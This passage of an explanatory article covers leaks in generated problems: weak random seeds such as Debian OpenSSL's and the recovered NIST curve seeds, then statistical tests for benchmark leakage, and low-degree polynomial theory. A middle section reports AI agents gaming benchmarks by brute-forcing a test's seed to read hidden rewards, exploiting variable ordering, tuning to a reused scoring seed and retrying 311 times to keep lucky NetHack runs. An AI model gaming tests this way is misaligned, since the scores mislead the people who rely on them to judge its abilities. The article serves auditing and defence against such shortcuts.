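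According to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*, a 2016 follow-up factored 313,000 of 81 million distinct keys. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that, in random samples of 10 million keys, the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021. Some of that decline could come from growth in the total number of keys, which makes a sample less likely to contain both keys of a vulnerable pair.

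### Trying every seed

Most programs that need random numbers calculate them from a starting number, called a seed. The same seed always produces the same output. If there are few possible seeds, anyone who knows the program can try each one until the output matches the published problem. That run also reveals the planted answer, however well the generator has hidden it from statistical tests.

Debian's version of OpenSSL had a flaw, discovered in 2008, that made its keys depend only on the type of machine and the program's process ID. Heninger (2017) puts the number of possible keys at 294,912 for each key length. An attacker could generate them all once and then look up any victim's key in the list.

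A search can succeed even when nobody knows which generator was used, as the recovery of the seeds behind a US encryption standard shows. The standard, adopted in 2000, includes several elliptic curves, equations that much of the internet's encryption relies on. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a 160-bit seed for each curve without explaining where it came from. A scrambling function turns the seed into one of the curve's coefficients, which should stop anyone from choosing the coefficient directly. But someone could try seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

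The best available story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had scrambled a joke sentence such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators searched for the sentence, and the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for it. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced the real origin in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude model solved the problem in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026). The employee who gave Claude the problem had not mentioned the story about the joke sentence.

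The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by rewriting the procedure:

1. Start drand48 with the current time, counted in seconds since 1970.
2. Take the next 20 bytes of output as a candidate seed.
3. Keep the candidate if it gives a valid curve, and otherwise return to step 2.

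For P-256, one of the standard's curves, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Six starting times reproduce ten published seeds exactly, which rules out coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds, so once someone suspects that drand48 was started from the clock, an ordinary computer can try every second.

The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda found no convincing reason why the NSA skipped the others.

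These seeds were already public, so finding their origin doesn't expose anyone's private key. It also makes a deliberate weakness less plausible. Even if the NSA had been free to choose any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it would have had only about a billion options (30 bits). A technique that two critics of the curves had proposed for planting a weakness needed 70 bits.

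### Agents that infer the generator

An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use other tools, can carry out such a search during a test. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks for ways to score without the intended skill. Their method, HackDetect, uses a language model to judge whether the benchmark exposed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether that made the score misleading.

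In the audits with complete coverage, Shao and colleagues found 352 runs with misleading scores. In 303 of them the agent had access to a published answer, and in only 7 the problem came from how the benchmark generated its tasks. The true number of generator cases could be higher, because the researchers rate generator patterns as the hardest shortcut to detect, since code that exploits them can look like ordinary good work. They also measured HackDetect's accuracy mainly on copied answers, where it found 29 of 38 cases.

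The audit counts 24 of 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering problems, as positive, but agents did not always use the shortcuts that were exposed. One of these tasks is to write a fast sorting program, which is timed in five trials on the same input, made from a fixed seed. An agent could have stored the sorted result after the first trial, but the one tested wrote a genuine sorting program. The only AutoLab task with a predictable generator is a search engine tested on documents with a fixed structure, and the agent's solution to that task was also compatible with honest design.

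Shao and colleagues constructed probes on tasks from another benchmark, MLS-Bench. One task is to design a strategy that learns which of several options gives the highest reward. The test program took its seed from a visible setting. An agent tried about 200,000 seeds before finding one that reproduced the first round's data, then computed the hidden rewards and chose the best option every time. Its score rose from about 0.4, typical of a genuine strategy, to a perfect 1.0.

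In the other probe, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects. The agent raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by considering only variables listed earlier as possible causes. Shuffling the variables would remove this leak.

These probes show that agents can exploit a generator, but not how often they do so unprompted. In 139 ordinary runs on MLS-Bench, the audit found no misleading scores.

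During the construction of *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of 134 long tasks, an agent inferred the seed that a scoring program kept reusing and optimised its solution for that seed. The task involved a simulated robot learning to walk. Shao and colleagues classified the case from the EdgeBench developers' report without examining the run, and they do not estimate how much it raised the score.

Shao and colleagues recommend drawing seeds from a source that an agent cannot enumerate and using fresh, secret inputs for every measured trial. However, fresh randomness lets an agent benefit from luck if it can submit repeatedly and keep its best result. EdgeBench's task based on the game NetHack had no set seed, and an agent exploited this by making 311 attempts and benefiting from the luckiest ones.

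## Statistical tests for leakage

People found most of the leaks in the earlier sections because they already suspected them. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular leak can run a series of tests, starting with the ones that take the least work. The first three examine the problems, and the last three examine how a model behaves on them.

### One feature at a time

The auditor lists simple features of the problems, such as the length of the text or the presence of a word, and checks whether each one predicts the answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use that name for tasks in which no single feature carries information about the answer. They measure departures from this ideal with a z-score:

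z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Here n is the number of problems with the feature, p̂ is the share of them that have a given answer, and p₀ is the share expected by chance.

The same formula works for a method that guesses the answer to every problem. Suppose a generator makes 5,000 yes/no problems, half of each kind, and guessing "yes" when a problem has more than 40 rules and "no" otherwise is right on 52% of them. The standard error is 0.71 percentage points, so z = 2.8. Without a leak, a result this far from 50% would occur about once in 200 tries, so an auditor who tried 1,000 features should expect about five such results by luck.

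The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of features. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the test for each of the 1,000 features can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.005%. This requires a z-score of about 4.06, or an accuracy of 52.9%. A leak that allows a true accuracy of 52.9% would be detected only half the time. For a 90% chance of detection, the true accuracy has to be about 53.8%.

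An auditor who has the generator can do better by making fresh problems. The auditor uses the first batch to pick, say, the five most suspicious features, then tests only those five on a second batch of 5,000. This lowers the threshold to 51.8%.

Rare features are harder to test because n is only the number of problems that contain them. A word that appears in 100 of the 5,000 problems has to occur with the same answer about 70% of the time to reach significance in the corrected test.

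Gardner and colleagues applied their test to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model judges whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. After correcting for having tested 28,000 words, they still found a very large number of leaks. Some involved words like "for" and "to", which are so common that even a slight imbalance is statistically significant. Such imbalances arise easily. If someone writing yes/no examples discards one in ten of the "no" examples that contain a certain word, the share of "yes" among the remaining examples with that word rises from 50% to 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

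The same reasoning applies to Infineon's RSA keys, which leave only two of the ten nonzero remainders when divided by 11. The chance that ten ordinary keys all fall on the same two remainders, whichever two those are, is at most 45 × 0.2¹⁰, or about 5 in a million. Correcting for 1,000 such checks raises that bound to about 0.5%, so ten keys are still enough to reject chance at the 1% level.

Single-feature tests would have caught the rule count in SimpleLogic and the word "not" in ProofWriter. An auditor who knows the planted answer can also test parts of a problem. In a naively planted 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 5,500 clauses, 57% of the 16,500 literals agree with the hidden assignment, which gives a z-score of 18.

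The test misses leaks that appear only in combinations, such as the pairs of literals in balanced 3-SAT formulas. Testing pairs of features reduces sensitivity only slightly. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and correcting for all of them raises the detection threshold from 52.9% to 53.8%, provided that each pair applies to all 5,000 problems. Computing time limits this approach, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the threshold.

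A significant result also doesn't show where the correlation comes from. Logic and graph problems have inherent regularities, so Gardner and colleagues' argument that every simple correlation in language understanding is spurious is too strict for these problems. To tell an inherent regularity from a flaw in the generator, the auditor needs a second generator.

### Telling planted problems from unplanted ones

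Instead of listing features, the auditor can let a classifier look for them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure, which an auditor could apply to planted problems as follows:

1. Label a batch of planted problems 1 and an equally large batch of unplanted ones 0.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
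4. Measure its accuracy on the problems set aside.
5. Compare this accuracy with 50%, using a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n test problems.

If the two batches come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance on new problems. Accuracy well above 50% therefore shows that planting left a trace, and the classifier's weights may show which features contain it.

Hidden cliques show how sensitive the test can be. In a graph with 10,000 vertices, planting a clique of 100 raises the number of edges by 0.7 standard deviations. A classifier that only counts edges can be right on 64% of these graphs. With 100 test graphs, the test would detect the planting 87% of the time at the 5% level, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for its power. With a clique of 30, the classifier would be right on only 51.2% of graphs, but about 14,000 test graphs would give a 90% chance of detection.

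Neither result would help a solver much, because sorting by degree finds few of the clique's vertices at either size. Detection is easier here than finding the clique, partly because the auditor can pool evidence from thousands of graphs, while a solver has only one.

A planted answer can sometimes be recovered even when the planting can't be detected, as with parity equations that have as many equations as variables and exactly one solution. The auditor should therefore also run any known exact method on the problems.

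The classifier test would have caught the excess of frustrated squares in tile-planted spin glasses and the eight clauses on the same three variables in Gal and colleagues' formulas. It misses any difference the classifier can't learn. A more flexible classifier finds more kinds of difference but needs more training problems, which leaves fewer for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this loss of data as a weakness, along with low power from counting only right and wrong answers. Both weaknesses matter less when a generator can supply more problems.

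Lopez-Paz and Oquab also checked for false alarms by running their test on samples from the same source. With conference papers on a single topic, the test detected a difference 0.2% of the time. An auditor can do the same with two batches of unplanted problems. A difference between the batches would suggest a mistake in the procedure, such as a file format that depends on the batch.

Generators like CLadder's don't plant answers, so there are no unplanted problems for comparison. The auditor can instead compare the "yes" problems with the "no" problems, which amounts to predicting the answer. A classifier that sees the whole problem might predict the answer by solving the problem, so the auditor has to restrict either what the classifier sees or what it can compute.

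### Predicting the answer from part of the problem

A partial-input baseline leaves out something a proper solution needs. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) introduced a dataset built from about 11,400 computer-checked proofs. Each example pairs a conjecture, the statement to be proved, with an intermediate statement that came up during the search for a proof. The task is to predict whether the final proof used the intermediate statement. Exactly half of the examples are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

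They trained three kinds of model with and without access to the conjecture. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, with a range where accuracy depended on how they encoded the text.

| Model | Without the conjecture | With the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 71 | 71 |
| Convolutional network | 82–83 | 81–82 |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 77–83 | 77–83 |

A statement's usefulness should depend on the conjecture it is meant to help prove, but none of the models did better when given the conjecture. A later model's score of 83% on HolStep, though far above 50%, therefore doesn't show that the model can relate a step to its goal.

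Some statements are useful in many proofs, and a mathematician might recognise them without knowing the conjecture, so the clue need not be a flaw in the dataset. But automated search produced many of the unused statements, and these may have a recognisable style. The useful statements are also longer, averaging 95 symbols compared with 77. Kaliszyk and colleagues did not test how well length alone predicts whether a statement is useful. They concluded that their models matched short patterns of characters and did no logical reasoning.

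A baseline that scores near chance is only weak evidence against leakage, because parts of a problem that are uninformative separately may still give away the answer when combined, as in the entailment problems with swapped conclusions.

The alternative is to give the whole problem to a predictor too simple to solve it. Pacchiardi and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature. They tried 13 ways of describing the text for each of their 19 benchmarks. Twelve used counts of words, word fragments and pairs of these, and the other used measures of readability and variety. They chose the best description on one set of questions and measured its accuracy on another. Using the same questions for both would have inflated the result, for the same reason that testing 1,000 features produces false alarms.

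Their benchmarks have between two and seven possible answers, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. They used Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

κ = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance).

On nine benchmarks, κ exceeded 0.2. For balanced questions, a κ of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy with two possible answers and 40% with four. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of questions. On a yes/no test with 95 questions, the size of the smallest sets in the study, 60% accuracy is slightly less than two standard errors above chance.

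Language models' scores covered a similar range on the benchmarks that word counts could predict and on those they could not, so the predictable benchmarks were not simply the easy ones.

A baseline of this kind would have caught the patterns in CLadder only if its features included the probabilities. An auditor should therefore run several baselines and report the best one's score on problems that were not used to choose it.

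### Changing one detail or changing the generator

Matched pairs begin to show what a model actually exploits, whereas the tests so far show only what a solver could exploit. The two problems in a pair differ in a detail that changes the answer, so any rule that ignores that detail gets exactly one of them right.

The auditor should count how many pairs a model gets completely right, because ordinary accuracy also counts the one correct answer a model gets in a pair when it ignores the crucial detail. A rule that always ignores the detail therefore has 50% accuracy without getting any pair completely right. A model that solves half the pairs and ignores the detail in the others has 75% accuracy, but gets only 50% of the pairs completely right.

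Edits to problems can also create new leaks. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, a set of edited problems has no single-word leaks if the edits change the answer half the time, whichever word they touch. They then examined BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about paragraphs, and a set of film reviews. In BoolQ, edits to a typical word changed the answer about 43% of the time, and almost all the single-word leaks disappeared from the edited questions. In the film reviews, every edit reversed the verdict, and the edited reviews leaked about as much as the originals.

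The likely reason is that editors leave most words in a review unchanged. If "amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, it will usually appear in negative ones after editors reverse every verdict. The two biases cancel when a dataset includes both versions of each review, but a test set made only of edited reviews has the opposite bias. Words that editors often insert to change the verdict, such as "not", can still help predict it even in the combined set.

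Pairs also fail when the crucial detail always lies in a recognisable place, as it did in NeuroUNSAT's twin formulas.

A cross-generator test can catch this sort of shortcut because a second generator is unlikely to produce the same patterns. This test exposed the problem in symbolic integration and SimpleLogic, and it would be the first to run on a model like NeuroUNSAT. It misses any leak the generators share. For instance, two generators that both select equal numbers of problems at each depth may introduce the same bias.

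False alarms are also common, because the second generator's problems may be harder or of a kind the model never saw. To help separate these explanations, the auditor can train one model on each generator and test each model on problems from both, as Lample and Charton did. If each model does well on problems from its own generator and badly on the other's, neither set is simply harder. Comparing only problems of equal length or depth removes the most obvious remaining difference. Finally, testing on a third generator not used in training can show whether a model trained on a mixture has learned a general method or only a separate set of patterns for each source.

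### Removing or reversing a suspected leak

The most direct test for a suspected leak is to remove it and see whether the model's answers change. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this test to define shortcut reasoning in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They count an answer as a shortcut if it is correct when a hint is present and wrong when the hint is removed. In one experiment, they trained small language models on mathematics questions whose index number was the correct answer. These models came to earn higher rewards during training than models trained without the hint, but did badly when the number was missing or misleading.

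Judging single answers in this way can mislead, because language models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose a model ignores the hint and has a 60% chance of solving each question on any attempt. On average, it will be right only with the hint on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of questions, and right only without it on another 24%. Only a difference between these two figures is evidence that the model relied on the hint.

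Removing the leak can also make a problem harder or less familiar for unrelated reasons. To allow for this, the auditor can subtract the loss of a second model that could not have learned the leak, such as the SimpleLogic model trained on balanced data.

Reversing a leak shows more clearly than removing it whether a model relies on the leak. When a useful clue is removed, a model that relied on it falls toward chance, but so does a model that is merely confused. When the clue points to the wrong answer, a model that follows it falls below chance, which confusion alone doesn't explain. This test requires enough problems where the clue is wrong. ProofWriter's test set has only 22 problems where the word "not" misleads, so each answer changes the score on them by 4.5 percentage points.

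An auditor who can't edit the problems can sort them instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues split each benchmark's questions by whether their word-count classifier answered them correctly, then compared the scores of 44 language models on the two groups. A model that uses the same clues should do better on the questions the classifier got right. Many models did on the leaky benchmarks, but some did not, and some showed a large gap on benchmarks with hardly any leak. The questions the classifier got right might also be easier for legitimate reasons, so sorting can't replace an experiment that changes the clue. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive.

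Reading a model's written reasoning is also a poor substitute. When Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for shortcuts in the written solutions of one model trained with the index numbers, its F1 score was 0.62 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of shortcuts found with the share of flagged solutions that did use a shortcut. A method that measured how early the model committed to an answer scored 0.90. This method can be used without knowing what the hint was, so it could help an auditor who suspects a shortcut but can't identify the leak.

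### Planting a known shortcut

If all these tests find nothing, either the model uses no shortcut or the tests are too weak. A positive control helps tell these apart. The experimenter plants a leak on purpose and measures how often the model follows it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with small transformers that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One model read the full record of the calculation, while the other, a recursive model, saw only the part it was working on.

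In one of the six constructions, the answer during training always equalled z, an intermediate result that appeared deep in the record. The expression raised z to the fourth power and added a number chosen to bring the total back to z. If z is 3, its fourth power ends in 1, and adding 2 gives a last digit of 3 again. A model could therefore copy z without doing the last steps. The test problems used a different added number. With 7 instead of 2, the correct answer is 8, but a model that copies z still answers 3.

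The shortcut rate is the share of test problems on which the model gives the answer the shortcut predicts. The table shows results for the model that read the full record and the recursive model's accuracy on the same altered problems, all in percent. Each percentage is based on 300 expressions.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy, link intact | Accuracy, link broken | Shortcut rate, link broken | Recursive model, link broken |
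|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a deep result | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
| Copy a hidden number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| Add up three early results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| Add up three late results | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Add up the positions of zeros | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The shortcut rate is much more informative than the fall in accuracy, because a model guessing digits at random would also lose accuracy but would match the shortcut only about 10% of the time. Rates of 70% to 99% therefore show that the model had learned the planted rule. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this, because accuracy was almost perfect as long as the shortcut gave the right answer.

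The recursive model did well because it had no access to the clues. Yang and colleagues had to block that access deliberately. In an earlier version, the visible part of the expression contained a disguised copy of z, and the recursive model learned the shortcut too. Raising z to the fourth power prevents this, because z⁴ has the same last digit for 1, 3, 7 and 9.

These shortcuts agreed with the answer in every training problem, while many natural leaks are far weaker. A model that follows a perfect clue might ignore one that is right 60% of the time. An auditor could plant clues of several strengths and find the weakest one that the model picks up. The same clues can show what the earlier tests are able to detect. If a baseline misses a planted leak, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none. Word counts, for example, would miss the last shortcut in the table, which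 depends on the answer's position.

### Testing all small patterns at once

Each test above covers only the features that someone listed or a classifier learned. Theorists can sometimes prove that a whole family of tests will fail. Their main tool is the low-degree polynomial, which Wein (2025) surveys in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*.

To apply it to a graph, give each pair of vertices a variable that is 1 if they share an edge and 0 if they do not. The number of edges is the sum of these variables, a polynomial of degree 1. A triangle is present if three variables are all 1, so counting triangles means adding up products of three variables, which gives degree 3. (This degree has nothing to do with the degree of a vertex.) A low-degree test computes some polynomial of degree at most D and checks whether its value is unusual. The low-degree advantage measures how well the best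 such polynomial f separates planted problems from null ones:

Adv = max over f of (average of f when planted − average of f when null) / (standard deviation of f when null).

The advantage is the largest expected z-score that any polynomial of a given degree can achieve on a single problem. An advantage of 0 means that every such polynomial has the same average on both kinds of problem.

For a hidden clique, for example, the simplest calculation counts each edge as +1 and each missing edge as −1, then multiplies these values around each triangle. The products average zero in a random graph, but every triangle inside a clique contributes +1. The table gives the expected shift, in standard deviations, for a graph with 10,000 vertices.

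| Clique size | Edges | Triangles | Four-vertex cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 17.6 | 51 | 218 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

For a pattern with v vertices, the shift is (k/√n)ᵛ times a constant. Larger patterns therefore reveal more when the clique size k is above √n, which is 100 here, and less when it is below. A test can combine many patterns, so proving that no such test works requires bounding their total contribution. Wein reports that all low-degree polynomials provably fail when k is far below √n, which is also where the known fast algorithms stop working.

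Such agreement between low-degree polynomials and the best known algorithms occurs in many planted problems. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins turned it into a conjecture that if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell planted problems from null ones. The conjecture applies only when the null distribution is completely random and relabelling the vertices does not change the planted distribution, and it covers only algorithms that still work after a fixed share of the edges is replaced with coin tosses. Gaussian elimination solves parity equations, although the advantage is zero even at very high degree. The last condition excludes this case because a little noise defeats Gaussian elimination.

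A stronger form of the conjecture predicts that if polynomial tests fail up to degree D, any successful algorithm needs roughly nᴰ steps. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted this in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They used an error-correcting code to hide the values of a random polynomial in a graph, then shuffled the vertices. Polynomial tests have exactly zero advantage up to a degree close to n, so the conjecture predicts a near-exponential running time. But an algorithm that reconstructs polynomials from heavily corrupted values recognises the graphs in about n^(log n) steps.

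In their second example, a matrix's largest eigenvalue reveals the planting, but low-degree polynomials fail to detect it. The entries of the null matrices are not independent, so the example falls outside the conjecture's conditions. It still contradicts the common belief that low-degree polynomials can imitate any simple eigenvalue method.

Since n^(log n) grows faster than any polynomial, the original conjecture survived until July 2026, when Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it too. Mao's generator gives each vertex a hidden list of bits and computes each edge from the lists of its two ends. Any small group of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, and "small" here can mean any chosen power of log n. To recognise the graphs, the algorithm takes these steps:

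1. Choose about log n vertices as anchors and √n others.
2. Record each other vertex's edges to the anchors as a column of zeros and ones.
3. Extend each column with the products of small groups of its entries.
4. Check by Gaussian elimination whether some of the columns add up to zero in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

The columns of a random graph are almost certainly linearly independent, but in a planted graph the hidden lists confine them to a small space, so some combination of them adds up to zero. This remains true with noise if the noise is low enough to leave enough columns unchanged. Testing for such a combination takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph.

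These counterexamples don't give a faster way to find hidden cliques, and low-degree polynomials still provably fail on small cliques. But that failure is now weaker evidence that every other fast method fails. Both graph constructions rely on algebraic structure, and Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture would have to exclude such structure when a fast algorithm can still detect it after noise is added. This gives auditors a reason to add algebraic checks, such as the rank of a matrix, to tests that count patterns.

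### What a passed battery of tests proves

A generator that passes every test has no leak of the tested kinds large enough to detect with the number of problems used. For example, a test of 1,000 single features on 5,000 problems would probably have detected any of those features that predicts the answer with at least 53.8% accuracy. It could easily have missed a feature with 52% accuracy, and it could have missed any feature not on the list. A report of a clean result should therefore give the features, the classifiers, the number of problems and the smallest leak that the tests could reliably detect.

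A test result applies only to the settings that the auditor tried. For example, the literal leak in naively planted formulas grows with the number of clauses per variable, so a test on sparse formulas would understate the leak in dense ones. A repaired generator should be tested again, because repairs can create or strengthen other leaks, as they did in balanced 3-SAT formulas and the brock graphs.

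Statistical tests also can't show that a generator's random numbers are unpredictable, as the seeds for the US encryption curves illustrate. The auditor has to check separately where the generator gets its randomness.
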